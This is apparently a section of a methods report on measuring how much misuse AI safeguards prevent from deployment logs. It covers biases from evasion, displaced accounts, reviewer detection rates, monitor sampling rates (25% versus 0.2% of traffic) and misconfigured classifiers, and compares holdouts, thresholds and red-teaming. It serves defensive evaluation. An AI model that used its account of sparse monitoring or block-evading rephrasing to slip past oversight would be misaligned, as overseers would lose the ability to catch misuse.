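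A safeguard log resembles the advertising study if a live risk score decided who was protected and nobody saved the score. It is closer to the study of friends if the rollout depended on stable facts, such as region or volume of use, and past behaviour predicts misuse well. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that their good result may not extend to rare or new behaviours, and much serious misuse is both rare and new.

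Gordon and colleagues found smaller errors when the counterfactual purchase rate was low. They suggest this is because a purchase by someone in the test group is then more likely to be due to the ad. That reason doesn't apply to a safeguard, which prevents outcomes instead of producing them.

A developer can save the score, threshold and rule behind every decision to protect an account. Gordon and colleagues doubt that ad platforms could justify the cost of storing the details of billions of auctions a day. But a developer who switches on a safeguard account by account needs to store only one record each time.

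### Protected accounts with no counterpart

If the developer switches the safeguard on for everyone at once, the log has no unprotected accounts from the same period. The analyst can only compare with an earlier period, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose a new way of tricking the system would have raised misuse from 1.25% to 1.5% without the safeguard, and the safeguard halves it to 0.75%. Comparing with the earlier period gives a reduction of 40% instead of 50%. If misuse had been falling anyway, the comparison would exaggerate the safeguard's effect.

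A fixed rule causes a similar problem for some accounts. Suppose the developer had protected every heavy user and left the light users as they are in the example. An analyst could still learn from the log that the safeguard prevented misuse in 50 light accounts, but the log would contain no evidence on the other 200, all heavy.

The analyst may not notice this if the feature is a message count rather than a yes-or-no category. Suppose every account with more than 1,000 messages a month is protected and no others are. The unprotected accounts average 300 messages and a misuse rate of 0.5%, and their rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per 100 messages. The protected accounts average 1,500 messages. If the programme allows negative weights, it balances the averages by extending the straight line, and estimates that the protected accounts would have a misuse rate of 1.7% without the safeguard.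 If misuse actually levels off at 1,000 messages, that rate would be 1.2%, and the analyst overstates the safeguard's effect by 0.5 points. If misuse climbs faster beyond 1,000 messages, the analyst understates the effect.

Access by invitation can separate the groups almost completely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical model weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only through an invitation programme for securing critical software. The invited organisations are a poor stand-in for the public, and no statistical weighting can correct for this when the two models are used to compare more and less protection.

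### Features recorded after launch

The safeguard can change anything the log records after launch, so adjusting for post-launch features can hide part of its effect. An extreme case is adjusting for the number of harmful answers each account received. If the safeguard works by stopping harmful answers, the adjustment compares protected accounts with unprotected ones that happened to receive equally few, and most of the estimated effect disappears.

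Ordinary features can also cause this error. Suppose the safeguard wrongly blocks many harmless requests, and 4,000 of the 20,000 protected heavy users write less as a result. An analyst who measures heavy use during the study period will classify 40% of protected accounts as heavy users instead of 50%. The estimated counterfactual rate then falls from 1.25% to 1.1%, and the safeguard appears to prevent 43% of misuse.

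Dropping accounts because of what they did after launch can exaggerate the effect. Suppose 100 of the 250 protected accounts that still misused the system closed before the ninety days ended because the blocks were a nuisance. If the analyst keeps only accounts that were open at the end, and no unprotected accounts closed, the protected group's misuse rate drops from 0.625% to 0.38%. The safeguard then appears to prevent 70% of misuse. The analyst should therefore fix both the list of accounts and their features at launch.

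### Misuse that moves elsewhere

Blocked users may open new accounts. Suppose the safeguard stops misuse in 250 accounts, but 100 of their owners open new, unprotected accounts and misuse the system there. The number of accounts with misuse then falls by only 150. If the analyst studies only accounts that existed at launch, the estimate is still 250.

Including the new accounts makes the error larger. They enter the unprotected group as light users and raise that category's misuse rate from 0.5% to 0.71%. The estimated counterfactual rate rises to 1.35%, so the safeguard appears to have prevented misuse in 291 accounts. The analyst counts the displaced misuse as prevented and also uses it to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard.

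One account's protection changes the outcomes of linked accounts even when they are all kept in one fold. A better outcome to measure is whether an account's owner misused the system on any linked account. This works only as far as the developer can find the links, which people who evade blocks have reason to hide.

If blocked users move to another company's service, the developer's log doesn't record what they do there. The estimate can then be right for the developer's own system and still overstate the safeguard's benefit to everyone else.

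Users also learn from each other. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. If they publish a wording that gets past the safeguard, the safeguard becomes less effective, and a ninety-day average will overstate how well it works by the end of that period. If the same wording also helps users without the safeguard, it raises the comparison group's misuse rate and inflates the estimated effect further. News of blocks and bans can deter misuse in the comparison group, which makes the safeguard look less effective than it is.

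### When the safeguard changes what reviewers see

So far the log has contained every violation. In reality, reviewers miss some, and a safeguard can change how many.

Suppose a safeguard has no effect on true misuse. People whose requests it blocks rephrase them until they get an answer, so 1.25% of protected accounts misuse the system, just as they would have without it. But the blocked exchanges contain no answers and the rephrased ones look more innocent, so reviewers have less evidence. They detect 80% of misusing accounts without the safeguard and 50% with it.

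| | True misuse rate | Share detected | Measured misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected accounts, without the safeguard | 1.25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Protected accounts, with the safeguard | 1.25% | 50% | 0.625% |

Measured misuse falls by 37.5%, and the analyst credits a useless safeguard with stopping 150 accounts. Perfect balancing weights would give the same answer.

In general, if reviewers make no false accusations,

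$$\frac{\text{measured rate with safeguard}}{\text{measured rate without}} = \frac{\text{true rate with safeguard}}{\text{true rate without}} \times \frac{d_1}{d_0},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the shares detected with and without the safeguard. If the two shares are equal, the percentage reduction is correct, although the number of accounts is too low. If they differ, the error can go either way. A classifier that sends everything it blocks to a reviewer may raise detection. If reviewers detect 80% of misusing accounts with the safeguard and only 50% without it, a safeguard that halves misuse will appear to reduce it by just 20%.

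False accusations matter because misuse is rare. Suppose reviewers detect 80% of misusing accounts in both groups but also wrongly confirm 0.2% of innocent ones. A safeguard that halves misuse would then appear to reduce it by only 42%, because it doesn't reduce the number of false confirmations.

Detection can also vary with the type of traffic. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's offline monitors sample 25% of impactful actions by common coding agents in the company's internal traffic, but only 0.2% of most other internal requests that involve tools. If one account committed ten violations, the chance of sampling at least one would be 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. Similar differences in a customer log would bias the comparison if protected accounts sent more of one type of traffic.

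### Correcting the outcome with hand-labelled samples

The analyst can estimate how much misuse the log misses by having people read the full records of a random sample of accounts from each group. The readers should use one definition of misuse and, as far as possible, not know which accounts had the safeguard. The sample must include accounts with no confirmed violation, because those accounts contain the missed cases.

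Let $M_i$ be the outcome in the log and $L_i$ the hand label. $R_i$ is 1 if account $i$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being drawn. The corrected outcome is

$$Y_i^c = M_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(L_i - M_i).$$

$R_i/\pi_i$ averages to one over repeated draws, so the corrected outcome $Y_i^c$ averages to $L_i$, even though readers label only a few accounts. The analyst replaces $Y_i$ with $Y_i^c$ in the final estimate and leaves the balancing weights unchanged.

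In the useless-safeguard example, a sample of 2,000 protected accounts would contain about 12 or 13 misusing accounts that the reviewers missed. Each sampled account represents 20, so these add about 250 to the 250 that reviewers confirmed. The corrected rate is 1.25%. The same correction raises the counterfactual rate from 1.0% to 1.25%, so the apparent effect disappears.

This is true on average, but the correction is noisy. With 2,000 labelled accounts from each group, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.25 points, too large to distinguish a safeguard that has no effect from one that lowers misuse by 0.375 points. With 10,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points.

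Reading suspicious accounts at a higher rate than others reduces labelling error. Suppose the 2,000 protected accounts that a classifier scores highest include 200 of the 250 missed cases. Reading 1,000 of those accounts and 1,000 of the rest lowers the labelling error in the number of misusing accounts from about 69 to 45. The analyst still has to read some of the rest, because otherwise the estimate would have to assume that they contain no missed cases.

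An easier check is to plant violations. The developer's staff could run 200 test accounts with the safeguard and 200 without it, break the same rules on all of them, and count how many violations the reviewers confirm in each group. If reviewers confirmed 100 with the safeguard and 160 without it, the estimate of $d_1/d_0$ would be 0.625, with a standard error of about 0.05. However, staff may not break rules the way real users do.

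### When the record is missing

Hand-labelling requires a record to read, and a setting that turns off a safeguard can also turn off part of the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of classifier flags.

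An analyst who measured misuse by classifier flags would have found none in this traffic. In the formula above, $d_0$ and the estimated counterfactual rate would both be zero, so every flag in the protected traffic would look like harm caused by the safeguard.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could partly rebuild the record. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

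Staff can find false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but to learn what the model missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Even if 3,000 sampled exchanges were all harmless, the rate of harmful ones could still be one in a thousand, or 133,000 out of 133 million. Even a complete record could not have shown how well the classifiers work on the public, because they were off for all of the contractors, who are a different population.

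The gap also shows that a log can misrecord who had the safeguard. An analyst who relied on the launch date would have marked these people as protected. If the safeguard is off for a random tenth of the accounts marked as protected in the invented example, the group's misuse rate rises to 0.69% and the safeguard appears to prevent 45% of misuse instead of 50%. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes another configuration error that the company was slow to notice, in which models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Analysts should check whether the safeguard actually ran, for example by sending it test requests from each product.

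Some records are missing because OpenAI does not keep the prompts or answers of eligible business customers who choose zero data retention, and its staff cannot review them. Its existing safety systems evaluate those customers' interactions one at a time, so they can miss misuse that is visible only across several. OpenAI is testing a new system that looks for patterns across interactions, but it gives staff only a narrow signal about the type of activity.

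If reviewers detect less misuse among these customers, the group with more of them will look safer than it is. Customers can choose to share their records when they appeal a decision, but those records are not a random sample. The analyst should usually leave these customers out and limit the conclusion to everyone else.

According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. By the end of a 90-day study, the first two months of conversations would be gone, so readers would have to draw and label their samples during the study.

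### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out hidden confounding can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much of it would change the conclusion. For balancing weights, a common approach is to consider how far the true weights could be from the estimated ones.

Suppose that knowing whether an account would misuse the system without the safeguard could change its odds of protection by at most a factor of $\Lambda$, compared with the odds given its features. The correct weight on a misusing account could then be up to $\Lambda$ times larger or smaller than the estimated weight. Because these accounts are so few, tiny changes to everyone else's weights are enough to keep the features balanced. The counterfactual rate therefore lies between

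$$\frac{\hat\theta_0}{\Lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda\,\hat\theta_0.$$

In the invented example, the estimated counterfactual rate is 1.25% and the protected accounts' misuse rate is 0.625%.

| $\Lambda$ | Possible counterfactual rate | Possible share of misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1.00% to 1.56% | 38% to 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.83% to 1.88% | 25% to 67% |
| 2 | 0.625% to 2.5% | 0% to 75% |

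Hidden confounding could explain the whole estimate only if $\Lambda$ is at least 2. The 95% interval, which also accounts for random error, starts to include zero when $\Lambda$ is about 1.7.

Whether a factor of 2 is large depends on the log. One way to judge is to leave out a feature known to matter and see how far the estimate moves. Leaving out heavy use would lower the estimated counterfactual rate from 1.25% to 0.8%, a factor of 1.56. A hidden cause would have to be stronger than heavy use to explain the effect away. It would also have to work in the opposite direction, so that among accounts with the same features, those that would misuse the system were less likely to get the safeguard. This is hard to believe if staff apply the safeguard to accounts they are worried about, but easier to believe if risky customers can opt out.

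Detection errors weaken the result in the same way, and the factors multiply. Suppose the protected accounts' detection rate is 0.625 times that of the unprotected ones, as in the case of the useless safeguard. The true reduction is then 20%, not the estimated 50%, and a hidden cause with a $\Lambda$ of only 1.25 could account for that remaining 20%. An analyst who checks each problem separately could wrongly conclude that the estimate is robust, because the two problems together could explain all of it.

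### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

Sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden confounding would matter, but not whether there is any. To check for hidden confounding, the analyst can use a negative-control outcome, one that the safeguard can't affect but that probably has the same hidden causes as misuse.

Suppose the safeguard in the invented example blocks requests for help with malware, so it should have no direct effect on whether people pay with stolen cards. With the same balancing weights, the rate of this fraud is 0.6% among the protected accounts and 0.4% among the unprotected ones. The difference is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The protected accounts seem to be riskier in some way that the features don't capture.

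If the hidden causes raise misuse in the same proportion as fraud, the true counterfactual rate is 1.5 times the estimate, or 1.875%, and the safeguard prevented misuse in 500 accounts instead of 250. That assumption is strong, so the analyst should report this result alongside the original estimate, not in place of it.

Matching fraud rates would have been only mildly reassuring. People who want to write malware may have little in common with people who use stolen cards. A safeguard might also reduce fraud indirectly by driving away people who do both, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

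Misuse in the ninety days before launch is often a better negative control, because it is the same behaviour and the safeguard did not yet exist. The analyst has to compute new weights using only features recorded before those ninety days, since balancing the groups on misuse during that period would make them match automatically. A remaining gap suggests hidden confounding, but it can overstate the confounding if the developer protected accounts right after a burst of violations. Some of those accounts would have committed fewer violations afterwards anyway, so their risk during the study may have been closer to that of the unprotected accounts than the gap suggests.

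## How have safeguards been measured on live traffic, and what designs are stronger?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cross-fitted balancing estimate for an AI safeguard. Jin and Zubizarreta applied their method to a health survey. Developers have published simpler figures from live traffic, mostly before-and-after comparisons, flag rates and counts of banned accounts. To judge such a figure, readers need to know what the developer compared and how it decided which cases to count.

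### Changes in a model's replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's replies to real users did not meet the company's guidelines before and after an update to GPT-5. The baseline is the version released on 15 August 2025, and there is no control group. The next table compares these estimates with the failure rates on difficult test conversations.

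| Type of conversation | Failures on tests, before and after | Reduction on tests | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50%, 3% | 94% | about 80% |

In two of the three areas, the improvement was smaller in live traffic than on the tests, so test results are a poor substitute for live measurement.

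A before-and-after comparison is safer here than it would be for misuse, because the outcome is what the model wrote, which the update changes directly, rather than what users did. But the mix of conversations may also have changed, and the self-harm figure includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. The labels are also uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small detection errors can change the estimates considerably.

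A later update added short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 16% to 52%, depending on the scenario. These figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk conversations, so they don't measure what happened in live traffic.

### Flags, bans and referrals

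Developers can test a classifier in a shadow deployment, where it scores live exchanges but doesn't block any. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The classifier, built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of queries.

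The 0.05% figure measures how often the classifier would interrupt users, not how much misuse it would prevent. A classifier that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same rate as a perfect classifier on traffic where 0.05% of queries were harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it for all production traffic. The rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% reported for the original system, but only about 32% lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the previous generation.

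The evidence that the classifier stops attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. This difference could be due to chance, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

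Enforcement counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025. A higher count in another period could reflect more misuse, but also more users, better detection or stricter enforcement of regional restrictions. Calculating a misuse rate would require the number of active accounts and a consistent definition of misuse. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referral count either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical, so readers can't derive a rate from them.

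Agreement between two detectors is another common measure. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation just after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. This could make screening a log cheaper, but the flags would be poor outcome labels. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, it would flag only about 7% of the conversations flagged by self-assessment.

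### The closest claim to prevented misuse

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) comes closest to estimating misuse prevented on live traffic. In a distillation attack, a company secretly collects a model's outputs to train its own model. Early evidence suggests that new defences cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company comparing how many reasoning tokens are extracted now with how many were extracted before.

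Such a large drop is unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation. But several defences arrived at around the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The measured amount would also fall if attackers found a way to avoid detection.

One of the defences could support a better comparison. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit a conversation's history, which blocks one way of extracting Claude's reasoning. An analyst could compare accounts created just before and just after that date. This would work for ordinary users, who probably didn't decide when to sign up with the restriction in mind. Attackers, however, can move their work to older accounts, which would raise extraction from those accounts and exaggerate the restriction's effect.

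### An estimator for model quality

Google has a related problem: did a better model cause people to use a product more, or did the publicity around its launch? Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks. Each user's exposure is the average quality of the model on each task, weighted by how much of that task the user did before the update:

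$$Q_i = \sum_c w_{ic}\,q_c.$$

Suppose a new version scores 4.41 on coding and 3.77 on creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time coding and 20% writing has an exposure of 4.28, and someone with the opposite split has an exposure of 3.90. The method tests whether users with higher exposure become more active, after adjusting for the version, earlier activity and subscription type. It uses old task shares because a better coding model could itself lead people to code more.

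In simulated data on 100,000 users over 26 weeks, the estimator recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect on active days. The task shares contain noise, which weakens the estimated relationship. Dividing the estimate of 0.876 by a reliability of 0.861 gave 1.017, close to the true value of 1.0. The same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes worse. For session duration, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.400.

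A safeguard study could use this design when a classifier covers only some topics, because people who mostly ask about biology are more exposed to a biology classifier than people who mostly write fiction. The comparison would assume that, without the classifier, misuse would have changed in the same way in both groups. Tribbia generated data that satisfy the corresponding assumption for engagement, so good recovery on those data doesn't show that real logs satisfy it.

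### Estimates from red-teaming

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that doesn't need a log. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. The risk it considers is that beginners might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards. Whenever the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it adds time to their score instead. A separate red team estimates how long it takes to get a new account.

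The results go into a model of how extra effort discourages misuse. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ with an unprotected assistant, $Q$ the number of requests made per day, and $E(r)$ the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. With safeguards, the chance of success satisfies

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

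For example, suppose that without safeguards, a beginner making ten requests a day would have a 20% chance of success after 30 days, and that evading the safeguards for those 300 requests takes another 60 days. The beginner then needs 90 days to reach the same 20%. If ten people a year would persist for 30 days but only one for 90, the expected number of successes among people who persist that long falls from two a year to 0.2.

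The number of people and their persistence come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, though a developer can choose cautious assumptions.

Red-teaming can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and it works for catastrophes that have never appeared in a log. Logs record what people actually tried, which developers otherwise have to guess when they write a safety case. A developer with good logs can improve on those guesses for fraud or common malware, but red-teaming and expert judgement will probably remain the main evidence for biological weapons.

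### Randomised holdouts

The most direct way to estimate prevented misuse is a randomised holdout, in which the developer leaves the safeguard off for a random subset of the accounts due to receive it. The misuse rate in this subset estimates what the rate would have been in the protected accounts without the safeguard. Unrecorded reasons for protecting an account don't bias the comparison, because on average they are equally common in both groups. The developer still needs the safeguard to run as assigned, reviewers to detect misuse equally well in both groups, and accounts not to affect each other.

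Platforms have run such experiments on their own protective measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Facebook randomly gave some users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that penalise low-quality content, such as clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. Stopping after one month would have given the wrong impression of the long-term effect, although the outcome was activity rather than rule-breaking.

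The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who regarded such reversals as rare. They also noted that long holdouts take engineering work and deny some users a better product. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, recommends a long holdout only when it would answer a clear question, such as whether "burn-in" effects change how people use a feature over time. Safeguards meet that standard because people who want to evade them have a reason to keep learning.

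The lottery should assign whole groups of linked accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a developer holds out 10% of accounts individually, someone with 20 accounts has an 88% chance of having at least one without the safeguard, and can send all their harmful requests through it. Assigning all 20 together lowers that chance to 10%, but the developer has to know that the accounts are linked.

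### Random order in a staged rollout

A developer who wants everyone to have the safeguard can still randomise who gets it first. Suppose the developer extends it to 10,000 accounts a month, in random order. In the first month, the analyst compares 10,000 protected accounts with 30,000 that are still waiting. By the third month, only 10,000 are waiting, but the first group has had the safeguard for three months, so the analyst can see whether its effect is fading.

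This has little downside if the developer couldn't have protected everyone at once anyway. The estimate can be biased if people change their behaviour because they expect the safeguard, for example by rushing to misuse the system before it arrives. Each newly protected group should be compared only with accounts that are still waiting, since the effect on earlier groups may still be changing. Once the last group is protected, no comparison accounts remain, so this design can't measure effects that appear only later.

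### Accounts near a threshold

Many developers can't randomise but use a fixed rule, such as switching on extra filters when an account's risk score reaches 0.80. Weighting fails under such a rule, but accounts scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, so a regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below the threshold.

Often the rule has exceptions. Suppose 10% of accounts just below the threshold are protected because of user reports, and 70% just above it. The misuse rate drops from 3.0% to 2.4% at the threshold. The effect of protection is then

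$$\frac{\text{jump in misuse}}{\text{jump in protection}}=\frac{-0.6}{0.6}=-1.0\text{ percentage points}.$$

It applies to accounts near the threshold that are protected only because they cross it.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design on 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one.

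Deleting a comment by a user with no recent violations led Facebook to hide or delete 0.12 fewer of that user's posts and comments over the next seven days. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so this is a reduction of about half. Users whose comments were deleted also posted less at first, but after 28 days only the reduction in rule-breaking was still detectable. Hiding comments had no clear effect.

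Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in threads with up to 20 earlier comments. This is direct evidence that protecting one account can change the behaviour of others. AI conversations are usually private, so the spillover may be weaker there, but people still share methods for getting around safeguards.

The study has two limitations that would also matter for an AI safeguard. It measures the effect only near the threshold, and deleting comments with much higher scores might have a different effect. It also measures rule-breaking by later moderation decisions, so people who learned to word their threats more carefully would seem to have stopped making them. With AI accounts, the analyst must also check that nothing else happens at the same score, such as a ban or a review, and that people can't adjust their behaviour to stay just below it.

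### Difference-in-differences

If the log covers the period before launch, the analyst can compare changes in misuse rates instead of their levels. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the protected accounts' rate minus the change in the unprotected accounts' rate.

This can remove a hidden difference that stays constant. In the earlier example of unrecorded warnings, the protected accounts' rate without the safeguard is 1.65%, but the weighted unprotected accounts' rate is 1.25%. If this gap of 0.4 percentage points existed before launch, the protected accounts went from 1.65% to 0.625%, while the others stayed at 1.25%. The estimated effect is −1.025 points, or 410 accounts, which is correct.

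The design assumes that the two groups' misuse rates would have followed parallel trends without the safeguard. Suppose a new way of tricking the system raises everyone's misuse rate by a fifth. The weighted unprotected rate rises by 0.25 percentage points to 1.50%, so the analyst expects that the protected accounts would have reached 1.90% without the safeguard. They would actually have reached 1.98%, because they started from a higher rate and a fifth of it is a larger increase. Comparing ratios would give the right answer here, but would fail if both rates had risen by the same number of points. Data from several earlier periods can help show which pattern fits better.

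The estimate will also exaggerate the effect if staff switched on the safeguard after a burst of violations that would have died down anyway.

### Objections to leaving accounts unprotected

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say platforms rarely randomise moderation because unmoderated content may harm other people and malicious users could exploit the gaps.

The objection about harm is strongest when the victims aren't users. A user may accept an experiment in the terms of service, but the target of a phishing campaign never agreed to it. One reply is that the developer doesn't yet know whether the safeguard works, and an ineffective safeguard also does harm by blocking legitimate requests and giving false reassurance. But the more confident the developer is that the safeguard prevents serious harm, the harder it is to justify withholding it.

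Several designs reduce the harm. Held-out accounts can keep all existing safeguards, so the experiment tests only the new one. The developer can also set a rule for stopping early and exclude the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Excluding them would lose little, because a holdout would contain too few such cases to learn from.

The invented developer could also randomise without removing anyone's protection, by extending the safeguard to about 3,500 of the 60,000 unprotected accounts, chosen by lottery. If the safeguard halves their misuse rate from 0.8% to 0.4%, about 14 will misuse the system instead of 28, and the analyst has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These accounts are at lower risk than the ones staff chose to protect, so the lottery doesn't show what the misuse rate of the staff-chosen accounts would have been without protection. Hidden reasons for protection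 matter most for those accounts.

The developer can address the security objection mainly by keeping the assignment secret and putting linked accounts in the same group. It can also protect every account opened after the experiment starts, so that attackers can't find an unprotected one by opening new accounts.

### Checking a log-based estimate with a small holdout

A developer can use a small holdout alongside the log to check whether the log-based estimate is believable. Suppose the invented developer leaves the safeguard off for a random 2,000 of the 40,000 accounts due to receive it. If the safeguard halves misuse, about 25 of the held-out accounts will misuse the system in 90 days, compared with 12 or 13 if they had been protected. The developer would have roughly an 80% chance of confirming that the safeguard has some effect, but about 12 more accounts would misuse the system.

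Finding an error in the log-based estimate takes a larger sample. In the example of unrecorded warnings, the estimated counterfactual rate is 1.25% and the true one is 1.65%. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The log-based rate has a standard error of 0.066 points, so the number $n$ of held-out accounts must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0165\times 0.9835}{n}+0.00066^2}\;\le\;\frac{0.004}{2.8},$$

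which gives about 10,000 accounts. A holdout of 2,000 would detect this error only about a third of the time, so agreement between the two estimates would be weak evidence that the log-based one is right.

The larger holdout would lead to about 60 extra misusing accounts if the log-based estimate is correct, and about 100 if the true rate is 1.65%. If the accounts belong to organisations of 20, as in the earlier example with a design effect of 1.95, the holdout would need more than 20,000 accounts, over half the group. If misuse were a hundred times rarer, even the simpler test of whether the safeguard works at all would need about 200,000 accounts, five times as many as the developer planned to protect.

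The analyst must leave the held-out accounts out of the log-based comparison, or the two estimates will share data. They should also write down the log-based estimate before seeing the holdout's results. Otherwise, they could keep changing the features until the two agreed.

If the log and holdout estimates disagree, the holdout is usually more credible, because fewer things can bias it. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music streaming company, in which observational methods often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. But if the safeguard makes misuse harder to detect or drives it to another company's service, both estimates will be too favourable, and their agreement will be weak evidence that either is accurate.

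If the estimate from a reasonably large holdout is close to the estimate from the log, the developer has some reason to trust the same method for the next safeguard without running another holdout. The workshop participants thought that even a few long experiments could be very valuable for checking other methods, but mainly for similar changes. Checking the method on a safeguard introduced region by region would therefore give little evidence that it works for one that staff switch on for accounts they suspect.
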